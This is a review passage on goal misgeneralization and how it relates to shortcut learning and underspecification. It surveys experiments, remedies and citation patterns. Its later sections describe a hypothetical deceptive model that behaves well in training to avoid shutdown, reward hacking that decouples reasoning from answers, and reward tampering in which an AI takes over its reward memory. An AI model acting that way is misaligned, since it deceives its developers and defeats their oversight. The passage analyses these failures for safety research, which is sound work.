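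Agents preferred colour in 2022 and shape in 2026, and the explanation is similar. In the 2022 maze, an object could be two or three pixels wide, so its shape was hard to see. Brown and Young's objects were 16 pixels wide. Visibility can't be the whole reason, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the simplified mazes, where the shapes were visible. The particular colours and shapes matter too. Brown and Young estimated that crosses, pluses and rings are stronger than any colour, but that red and blue are stronger than diamonds. Their agents also had different convolutional networks from those of 2022. Neither result supports a general rule that game-playing agents prefer colour or shape.

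### Two policies in one language model

Language models allow a cleaner test of whether a failure comes from lost ability, because a researcher can ask the same question under two different conditions. Barzdukas and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to behave in two ways. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice science questions that began with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half of the example answers, a character called Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions. In the other half, a character called Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, so the researchers could see which behavior the model was following. After this stage, the model answered as Alice or Bob about equally often.

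The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Across five random seeds, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

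Training can select one policy from a mixture without changing any of the policies. Let policy $i$ have weight $w_i$, proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and average reward $r_i$ on the training questions, and let $\bar{R}$ be the average reward of the mixture. Following the gradient of $\bar{R}$ changes $\eta_i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar{R})$. If Alice earns 0.6 on A questions, Bob earns nothing and their weights are equal, then $\bar{R}$ is 0.3. In that case $\eta$ rises at a rate of 0.15 for Alice and falls at the same rate for Bob, so Alice comes to dominate the mixture.

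If two policies tie for the best reward, the one with the larger weight grows faster, which widens any initial lead. One of the experiments seems to show this. The researchers labelled questions with years and fine-tuned a model on examples of three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2025 policy made up 15% of the examples and the 2026 policy 5%. These two policies should do equally well on 2025 questions, yet after reinforcement learning on those questions the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, at least four times as often as the 2026 policy. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96%, and accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Small differences in the starting point could similarly decide which of several equally rewarded policies a model learns, which is one way for underspecification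 to produce different results from the same reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the main result with three other models and in a version with 20 policies. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The researchers argue that these failures are not failures of capability, and the identical questions make that convincing. But it is doubtful that refusing B questions amounts to pursuing a goal, and "the label triggers a refusal" describes the behavior just as well. The researchers also put the bad policies into the model themselves. They describe the setup as artificial and offer it as proof that such failures can happen, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces them.

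*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training language models on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was option A. The reward was correct for every training question, but the reward training itself led the models to pursue that position instead of the right answer. The paper calls this a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization.

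Geirhos and colleagues would presumably call it a shortcut, since "choose A" is as simple a rule as "look for snow". The best reason to prefer the newer name is the paper's finding that the reward separated the models' reasoning from their choice of answer. A model that works out the right option and then picks A still has the ability it needs for the intended task, whereas the snow classifier may never have learned to recognise a wolf. According to the paper, the wider literature on language models calls this family of failures reward hacking. The paper's title also uses that name, although here the reward contained no error for the models to exploit.

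## Whether the names lead to different remedies, 2022 to 2026

The name for a failure matters if it helps a developer choose a repair. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warned that the usual ways of improving generalization might be useless or even harmful against goal misgeneralization. Researchers have since tried remedies on agents that pursue a proxy and on robots that rely on shortcuts. Most of the remedies that worked were the usual ways of improving generalization, or close to them.

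### More varied training data

The first remedy Shah and colleagues list is more varied training data. They tried it on CoinRun by placing the coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end of each level. When the stretch covered 20% of the level, the agent could find coins anywhere in new levels. For the agent that followed the anti-expert, its developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to follow.

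This remedy doesn't require the idea of a goal, since it would work the same way for the wolf classifier. In both cases, the difficulty is that someone has to guess before deployment which features need to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often fail to include the right variety even for image classifiers.

### Choosing levels by regret

An algorithm can do some of that guessing. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary, a part of the training program that chooses the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is highest. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, under the reward function $R$, the regret is

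$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^R$ is the expected return and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on the worst mix of levels that the adversary can find for it.

In an example with invented numbers, the cheese is in the corner in level A and somewhere else in level B, and 99% of the training levels are copies of A. The best possible return is 1 in both levels. One policy always goes to the corner. The other goes to the cheese but is a little slower because it has to look for it.

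| Policy (invented numbers) | Return in A | Return in B | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The corner policy has the better average, so ordinary training would tend to pick it. But its regret is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the adversary would choose B every time. The corner policy then earns nothing, and the agent has to learn to go to the cheese. This works without any information about which proxy the agent has learned, or whether it has learned one.

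Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret would not work as well. If a wall sealed off the cheese in a third level, every policy would score 0 there. An adversary that selects for low return would keep choosing that level, although the agent can't learn anything from it. An adversary that selects for high regret would not, because the regret there is 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on levels chosen for low return can still allow goal misgeneralization when the best possible return is low in some levels.

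They also prove that if training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest that any policy could achieve, then its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in all of them, with a worst-case regret of 0. The trained policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and its regret on any mix of levels can't exceed its worst-case regret. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the cheese policy in the example meets this condition and the corner policy does not.

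The guarantee has several conditions:

- The levels the agent meets in deployment must be among those the adversary can choose.
- The reward must favour the true goal in all of them.
- The agent must be able to observe the level it is in. A weaker version of the guarantee covers agents that can't.
- The adversary must find the worst mix. If it only comes close, the guarantee loosens in proportion to the shortfall.

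The proof doesn't use the proxy. Its guarantee limits the loss from any cause, so it covers an agent that gets stuck as well as one that goes to the wrong place. Earlier researchers had promoted this kind of training as a way to learn from less experience and keep an agent's skills intact in new conditions, so it was already the kind of generalization technique that Ngo and colleagues expected to fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think it may work better as systems improve, because a more capable system should make a better adversary.

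A closely related method in research on shortcuts, distributionally robust optimization, concentrates training on the groups of examples with the highest error. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, it may not be enough without careful regularization, which limits how closely the model fits its training data.

### Where the adversary helped and where it failed

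Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner of a maze, and in the second it is usually on a dish. The third has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The researchers varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the true goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

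With ordinary training on a fixed mix, the agents misgeneralized in the first and third worlds until that share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the dish world. Langosco and colleagues had found that random coins in 2% of levels removed most of the failures in CoinRun, so the required share evidently depends on the game.

The researchers tried one adversary that stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. A second adversary also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with any version of either adversary generalized correctly when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The editing adversary did well in all three worlds when the researchers gave it the exact regret, even if only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. They could calculate the exact regret only because an algorithm can solve such simple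 mazes.

Without a solver, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return, and the researchers used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. If the agent in the invented example has never found the cheese in level B, its highest and latest returns there are both 0. The estimated regret is then 0, although the true regret is 1, and the adversary drops the level the agent most needs. In the world with keys and chests, the editing adversary with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a similar bias explains this, their worst result, because an agent there is unlikely to get a high return by chance when chests are rare.

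When no training level separated the goals, neither adversary could help, because the standard edits never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, the editing adversary prevented the failure.

### Learning the reward instead of the behaviour

Other remedies involve finding out what the agent should be pursuing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the usual way, with the coin at the right-hand end. They then let it explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin elsewhere, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. Their algorithm produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training but differed on the new images. One favoured reaching the coin and the other reaching the right-hand end.

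The researchers propose showing a person one high-scoring image for each function and asking which is right. The answer gives the agent one bit of information. The agent then practised for 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. In another version, the agent maximised the average of the two functions without anyone being asked.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
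|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two reward functions | 65.42% |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row matters because the coin is often in the agent's path, so even an agent that ignores it gets it more than half the time. The paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The algorithm belongs to Aligned AI, a company where some of the researchers work, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

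Armstrong and colleagues credit work on classifiers for the idea of training several models that rely on different features and then choosing one. Their reward functions are much like classifiers themselves, since they learned to tell images that brought a reward from images that didn't. The idea of a goal still makes some difference to the remedy, though, because an image classifier is ready to use once chosen, while this agent still had to learn how to reach coins in awkward places. Having a reward function let it practise without anyone judging its moves.

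In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to help produce a reward function for an agent in the cheese maze. They placed the cheese at random within a corner region whose size ranged from 1 to 10. After two thirds of the training, they gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 300 of the agent's runs and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of the queries, its answer mentioned the overlap between the cheese and its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward network on those choices and used it as the reward for the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes.

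The agents did better in the test for seven of the ten region sizes, and the gain was largest at size 4. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, on a test where half the paths reached it. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, so a supervisor may not need to be able to do a task to supervise it.

The new reward penalised going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so it made no difference when the agent trained only in mazes with the cheese in the corner. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their agent practise on levels with moved coins. A better reward function therefore isn't enough if the agent never encounters a situation where the two rewards differ.

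### Asking for help

Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping all the rules that fit the training data and deferring to people where those rules disagree. They warn that such a system may be too cautious if it waits for every rule to agree. The older literatures contain similar ideas. De Haan and colleagues could search for the right causal graph by asking an expert about the situations where the candidate policies disagreed most, and D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a classifier disagreed much more on unfamiliar pictures.

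Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested a single CoinRun agent that could ask an expert to choose its next action. The expert was another agent, which the researchers had trained with the coin in random places. The first agent asked for help when it was unsure, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold based on its training runs.

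With all five uncertainty measures, asking for help worked better than having no help, even when the agent asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual observations, which worked better, especially when applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen. However, asking at random moments did about as well as this program and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. The researchers suspect that random requests often brought expert guidance early, before the agent could make a mistake.

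To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The program that received the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all.

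If they are right, the standard example of goal misgeneralization may be a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agent would have to learn to recognise coins before it could pursue them. The evidence is indirect, since Trinh and colleagues didn't try to tune the agent. It may also not apply to other games, because Mini and colleagues found that a maze-solving network did track the cheese.

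### Robots that follow the camera

Researchers who use the older vocabulary have found the same problem in robots that learn by imitation. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. They simulated the setting of one part of the collection and told three of the policies to do a task shown in that part, putting a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a coke, a task from a different part.

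The researchers blame how the collection was assembled from smaller datasets. Each dataset has little variety, because moving cameras and changing rooms is laborious, and the datasets barely overlap. A policy can therefore use the camera's viewpoint to infer which dataset a scene resembles, and so which task to do.

They make the argument exact for two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common. Within each dataset, task and viewpoint are independent. Let $C$ be the total entropy of the tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets. Entropy measures variety in bits: it is 0 when there is only one option and 2 when there are four equally common ones. The strength of the link between task $u$ and viewpoint $v$ across the whole collection, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

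$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}.$$

If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset, but that only narrows the task down to four possibilities.

Xing and colleagues also argue that the link weakens as the datasets come to share tasks and viewpoints. The frequencies of those tasks and viewpoints also have to match. Suppose both datasets contain the same two tasks and two viewpoints, but task 1 and viewpoint 1 each appear in 90% of the first dataset and 10% of the second. In the combined data, 82% of scenes from viewpoint 1 show task 1.

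In simulation, the researchers paired each of two ranges of viewpoints with a different set of object positions during training, then swapped the pairings in the test. Three kinds of robot policy went from no success to some success when the researchers widened each range or moved the two closer together. The policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task properly.

More variety doesn't always help. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's test success fell to zero. Each viewpoint now matched only one task, so the added variety created a better shortcut.

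They also tested the remedy on a real robot arm. The original data showed one object from one camera and a second object from another, and the arm learned to choose its action based on the viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

| Data used to train the robot arm | Reliance on the shortcut (0 is none) | Success rate in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
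| The same, plus a third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The new recordings showed that the same instruction could occur with either viewpoint, so the policy could no longer rely on the viewpoint alone. They did not show the first two objects from the unfamiliar cameras, which is encouraging because a developer may not have to record every combination that could come up.

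A robot arm that skilfully carries out the wrong instruction could easily count as goal misgeneralization. Xing and colleagues call this behaviour a shortcut, and their remedy is much like moving the coin in CoinRun.

### How much artificial variety to add

Generating artificial data is cheaper than recording new episodes, but it can degrade the original data. In "Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization", the researchers generated new versions of real robot videos with different backgrounds and lighting, while keeping the robot's movements the same. They then trained clothes-folding policies on different mixtures of real and artificial data and measured how far the predicted movements were from the correct ones.

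| Real to artificial data | Error in new scenes | Error in familiar scenes | Overall robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| 100:100 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56.37 |
| 100:200 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60.29 |
| 100:300 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 36.56 |
| 100:400 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 53.91 |
| 100:500 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 41.54 |

Equal amounts of real and artificial data cut the error in new scenes by almost 99%, but the error in familiar scenes rose by about 70%. At three parts artificial to one part real, the error in new scenes jumped. The researchers call this transition the "Decoherence Point" and say a developer can predict it before training from a measure of how coherent the combined data are. Their measure reaches its lowest value there. But performance largely recovered at four to one, so the jump looks more like an isolated spike than a limit. Even at three to one,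 the error in new scenes was about a third of what it was without artificial data.

The improvements on physical robots are large, although each success rate comes from only 20 attempts. Diffusion Policy, a common type of robot policy, picked up a toy in 55% of attempts in familiar conditions and 0% with a new background. Training with the chosen mixture raised these figures to 70% and 85%. The trials compared the mixture only with training on real data alone, so they show that artificial variety helps, but not that the method for choosing the proportions does.

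### A model that knows its behaviour is unwanted

All these remedies rely on situations in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the target lead to different behavior. Even the CoinRun agent that asked for help got it from an expert trained with the coin in random places. The remedies would probably fail against Shah and colleagues' extreme case, a system that behaves well in training so that its developers don't shut it down. If the system can tell training from real use, it will do the intended thing in any level the developers add. An adversary searching for levels with regret would find none, and the minimax guarantee wouldn't cover real use, because the adversary can choose only training levels.

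Shah and colleagues accept that complete robustness may be impossible, but they expect the worst failures to come from models that actively deceive people. Such a model must in some sense "know" that its actions are not what its developers intended, since otherwise it would have no reason to deceive them. Shah and colleagues suggest two ways to look for this knowledge.

One proposed remedy is interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. Ordinary training scores only a model's outputs, while interpretability tools might let developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. Shah and colleagues warn that training might then produce a model that deceives the tools as well.

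The other is to have models help evaluate other models. In debate, for example, two models compete, and each earns reward for credibly demonstrating flaws in the other's behavior. In many such proposals, the evaluator shares parameters or internal activity with the model it evaluates. Ideally, this gives the evaluator access to any information the original model has about its own bad behavior, so the evaluator can reveal it. Shah and colleagues offer these as research directions and report no experiments on them.

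Interpretability has clear counterparts in work on shortcuts. Shah and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 paper on bias in image captioning when they discuss getting good outputs for good reasons. They also mention a 2020 method, tried on skin lesion pictures, that penalises a network when explanations of its predictions conflict with what people already know. In the wolf and husky experiment, seeing which parts of the pictures mattered led most of the students to notice the snow. Xing and colleagues want similar tools to find out which shortcuts large robot policies use.

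Evaluation by a model that shares the original model's knowledge has no such close counterpart. Examining the snow classifier this way might reveal that it relied on snow, but not that it was hiding anything, because the classifier has no information about what its developers wanted. The nearest equivalent is Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks had often learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight. Their repair still relied on the usual remedy of labelled examples without the spurious correlation.

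The remedies that go furthest beyond the older literatures therefore depend on what a model has learned about its developers' intentions, but goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, can occur without that information.

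## How the literatures cite one another, 2020 to 2026

Most of the remedies that worked against goal misgeneralization closely resembled methods that other researchers had developed for ordinary failures of generalization, so the two groups had good reason to read each other. Alignment researchers did cite the older work, but each paper cited a different part of it. Researchers who cited the same source or used the same word also interpreted it differently.

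### Who cites whom

The rows of the table are four papers from the alignment side. Two are the founding papers of 2022, and two are 2026 papers that compare their subject with shortcut learning. The columns are the papers that introduced the three older names, *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), and the founding paper by Langosco and colleagues.

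| Citing paper | De Haan (causal confusion) | Geirhos (shortcut learning) | D'Amour (underspecification) | Kirk (survey) | Langosco (goal misgeneralization) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | (same paper) |
| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brown and Young, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barzdukas and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

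None of the four papers cites all three older papers, and only Brown and Young cite the one on causal confusion. This is a very small sample. The two papers from 2026 are in the table because they mention shortcuts, so they probably cite the older work more than a typical paper on goal misgeneralization does.

Citations could not run the other way at first, because the three older papers came out in 2019 and 2020, before anyone had published an experiment on goal misgeneralization. Some later researchers on causal confusion used the newer term. Tien and colleagues explained why their misleading reward functions were not a case of it, and Chen and colleagues called it one possible result of causal confusion. Both teams worked on rewards learned from human preferences, which alignment researchers also study, so their usage is little evidence of how researchers in vision or robotics use the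 term.

Missing citations also don't prove that researchers were unaware of each other. Langosco and colleagues thank Robert Kirk, the first author of the survey, for comments on a draft. They cite a 2021 paper on out-of-distribution generalization led by David Krueger, one of their team, together with "Invariant Risk Minimization", the source of the coloured digits. They suggest that such methods might help an agent learn "the true cause of the reward it receives". This is very close to de Haan and colleagues' diagnosis, but Langosco and colleagues don't mention causal confusion. That is understandable, since de Haan and colleagues studied agents that copy an expert and have no reward.

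### What the founding papers took from the older work

Langosco and colleagues use the robustness literature to explain why goal misgeneralization happens. They cite Geirhos and colleagues for the idea that a proxy may rest on features that the network's inductive biases favour. They cite D'Amour and colleagues for the point that many patterns can explain the training data equally well, so a developer may have to supply more information to choose between them. They say this ambiguity made goal misgeneralization unavoidable in their own CoinRun and maze experiments unless the inductive biases happened to match what the developer wanted.

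They credit alignment researchers, however, with the distinction between losing a skill and misusing it. They say Hubinger and colleagues and Mikulik were perhaps the first to draw it explicitly, in 2019, and that earlier work on out-of-distribution generalization had largely failed to. They also mention an older name, the "reward-result gap", which Leike, Krueger and colleagues used in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018) for the difference between what a model was optimized for and what it appears to optimize. So they present goal misgeneralization as a known kind of failure with an added distinction, and they call the existing work "largely complementary" to theirs.

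Their paper also draws a comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches an agent and tries to infer its reward function. More than one reward function usually fits what the agent does. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), separated two reasons for this. Representational unidentifiability arises because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, leave the ranking of policies the same. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would make different behaviour optimal in another situation.

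Only experimental unidentifiability, where goals that fit training equally well lead to different behavior elsewhere, can cause goal misgeneralization. If the coin is moved away from the far wall, an agent that values every coin at 20 points instead of 10 still goes to the coin, but an agent that values the wall does not. D'Amour and colleagues made nearly the same distinction for predictors, since a tie between models on held-out data is harmless if the models also agree on other data. This suggests that alignment researchers could have derived much of their account of the cause from either inverse reinforcement learning or the underspecification literature.

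Shah and colleagues make less use of the older vocabulary. They cite D'Amour and colleagues when they mention underspecification as one way to describe the broader robustness problem. The November 2022 version of their paper has 57 references, which don't include Geirhos and colleagues but do include several of the original studies of misleading cues in images, such as those on pneumonia, skin lesions, and wolves and huskies. A reader who follows these references will find much of the evidence that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, but not the framework that connects it to shortcut learning.

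### A parallel in an appendix

Brown and Young cite Geirhos and colleagues and de Haan and colleagues together, in one sentence of an appendix. They compare their maze results, in which conspicuous features guided the agents, to earlier findings that networks exploit shortcuts and spurious correlations because these are often easier than generalizing robustly. This explanation fits the shortcut literature fairly well but causal confusion only in part. De Haan and colleagues' imitator in Pong used the misleading input because it predicted the expert better, not because it was an easier route to the same score.

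The appendix also suggests that grokking, an effect from research on ordinary generalization, might apply to goals. In grokking, a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Brown and Young suggest, but did not test, that with far longer training, the conspicuousness of a feature and the values an agent learned early might matter less. In the coin game, longer training on the same levels would never penalise running to the wall, so any improvement would have to come from a slow change in which of the two rules the training method favours.

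Brown and Young cite earlier findings that convolutional networks sort objects by shape rather than colour, which agree with their own results. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard image networks prefer texture to shape. The findings are compatible because they compare different pairs of features, but "networks prefer shape" would be a bad summary of either literature.

Both groups also drew on research on animal learning. Geirhos and colleagues used it as a warning, citing rats that seemed to see colours but were smelling the paint. Brown and Young used it to make predictions. Their method strongly resembles the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, in which an animal learns from a reward in proportion to how far the reward exceeds what it expected. The model predicts blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies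 the light. Likewise, agents trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses much less than they otherwise would have, because red already predicted the reward.

### Where shortcuts belong

The papers in the table disagree about how shortcuts relate to goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues treat a classifier's use of unreliable features as a similar problem in a neighbouring field. Shah and colleagues count such classifiers as examples of goal misgeneralization. Barzdukas and colleagues write that shortcut learning can be viewed as a failure of capability, citing Geirhos and colleagues.

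The view of Barzdukas and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the article they cite, in which Geirhos and colleagues say that a network relying on a shortcut does generalize, though in an unintended direction. Barzdukas and colleagues later cite the same article for the role of surface statistics in generalization failures, a use closer to its argument.

One reason for the disagreement is that "shortcut learning" has broad and narrow meanings. Geirhos and colleagues use the broad one, which covers any rule that passes standard tests and then fails. Xing and colleagues, who studied robots, give a narrower definition. They divide what a policy observes into task-relevant factors $u$, which influence the right action $y$, and task-irrelevant factors $v$, which don't. If $x$ is the whole observation, a policy $\pi_\theta$ has learned a shortcut when

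$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \neq \pi_\theta(y \mid u),$$

which means that the irrelevant factors affect its choice. This can happen when the two kinds of factor are linked in training, so that $p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$.

This definition doesn't mention competence or goals, so one can apply it to the alignment researchers' examples:

- **The coin game.** The coin's position is relevant and the position of the far wall is not, except as an obstacle. In training they always coincided. The agent went to the wall when they came apart, so it had learned a shortcut.
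- **The language model that answered as Alice or Bob.** The label "Distribution: B" has no effect on which answer to a science question is right, but the model refused when it saw the label. This is also a shortcut, although Barzdukas and colleagues present the failure as something other than lost capability.
- **The maze with keys and chests.** Keys are relevant, because the agent needs them to open chests. An agent that collects too many is giving a relevant factor the wrong weight, so its detours don't count as a shortcut under this definition. Its attempts to reach the keys in the inventory display do count, because that display is not a place where it can pick up a key.

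The detours for surplus keys would still be a shortcut in the broad sense, because the rule behind them worked in training and failed when keys became plentiful. So whether all goal misgeneralization is shortcut learning depends partly on how one defines a shortcut. Under the narrow definition, these detours are the best counterexample from the early experiments.

### Opposite meanings of "underspecification"

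"Underspecification" causes more confusion than "shortcut", because two groups of alignment researchers use it for opposite sides of the same distinction. Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization, but not specification gaming, to underspecified feedback. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction, between goal misgeneralization and what they call goal misspecification, a failure to specify the goal properly. But they say goal misspecification is often due to under-specification, and they attribute goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data.

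They can use the word this way because they are asking whether the developer's request is clear. They call a goal under-specified when it has several interpretations and the system may pursue one that people did not intend. For example, a system told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases might conclude that the best way is to eliminate all life. They doubt that anyone could close every such gap, because the list of unacceptable behaviours would be exponentially long.

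Shah and colleagues assume that the developer has already chosen a way to score behaviour, and ask whether the scores given in training are enough to identify the goal. The coin game is underspecified in their sense but not in Bengio and colleagues'. The table compares these two uses of the term with those of D'Amour and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues.

| Researchers | What may be underspecified | The coin game |
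|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | The training setup, which may return different models with nearly equal held-out scores | Underspecified if training could have produced either rule |
| Langosco and colleagues | The link between situations and reward | Underspecified |
| Shah and colleagues | The feedback, which several goals may fit | Underspecified |
| Bengio and colleagues | The goal itself, which may have several interpretations | Correctly specified, because the agent earns a reward only for the coin |

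If the reward in the disease example depends only on how few diseases there are, Shah and colleagues would call the feedback incorrect, because the best behaviour by that measure is terrible. More training data would not help, since every example would reward the same thing. The coin game, by contrast, can be fixed without changing the reward function, by adding training levels with the coin in other places.

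A 2018 scheme, which Shah and colleagues take from Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team, shows how the two uses of "underspecification" differ. It distinguishes the ideal objective (what the designers have in mind), the design objective (what they use to build the system) and the revealed objective (what best describes the system's behavior). Bengio and colleagues use "under-specification" for a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while Shah and colleagues use it for the gap between the design and revealed objectives. D'Amour and colleagues' definition doesn't involve goals, so it can apply to an epidemic forecast as easily as to an agent.

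Bengio and colleagues' phrase "a limited amount of data" could also mislead someone who knows only the classifier literature. The coin-game agent's data lacked variety, so more levels with the coin at the far end would not have helped.

The two groups use different vocabulary but propose similar remedies. Shah and colleagues would have a system defer to people when the rules that fit its training data disagree. Bengio and colleagues propose a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and that would block another system's action if any plausible interpretation of a safety rule made a violation too likely. If the limit were 5% and three interpretations gave chances of 0.1%, 0.2% and 8%, the system would block the action because of the third, even though the average is under 3%. Like Shah and colleagues' proposal, this could be too cautious, because one unlikely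 interpretation can stop a harmless action.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025) uses "goal misgeneralization" as Shah and colleagues did in 2022. Their paper also came from DeepMind, so this shows that the usage lasted within the laboratory, not that others had adopted it.

### When the newer name covers more than its definition

Researchers have also used "goal misgeneralization" in different senses. Bengio and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues for the term but explain it as a mismatch between the intended goal and the AI's "internal representation of its goal". Shah and colleagues' definition expressly avoids requiring such a representation. Under Bengio and colleagues' explanation, researchers would have to find a goal inside the coin-game agent's network before they could say that it had misgeneralized its goal.

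Bengio and colleagues also describe reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization. An AI's rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and a system that understood this could take control of the memory and write in the highest value. They compare it with a bear cub that learns tricks in return for fish and, once grown, may realise that it can take the fish from its trainer.

Reward tampering is hard to reconcile with Langosco and colleagues' view that a system which has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on its training reward. A system that overwrites its reward gets the highest possible number in memory, but the original reward function might give its actions in the world a score of zero. Tampering therefore counts as misgeneralization only if "the reward" means the function that the developer wrote, and not the number that training uses. Bengio and colleagues also argue that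 tampering is the uniquely correct way for a reward-maximizing AI to generalize, which makes "misgeneralization" a strange name for it.

Even when "reward" has a fixed meaning, the name for a failure can depend on something that isn't visible in the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that a misspecified reward can produce similar failures if it matches the developer's wishes in training and departs from them later. For example, a developer who has only seen levels with the coin at the far end might write a reward for touching the end wall. In levels with the coin elsewhere, the resulting agent would run past it to the wall, just as the real CoinRun agent did. Langosco and colleagues would call the imagined case reward misspecification and the real one goal misgeneralization, because the code rewards touching the wall in the first and reaching the coin in the second.
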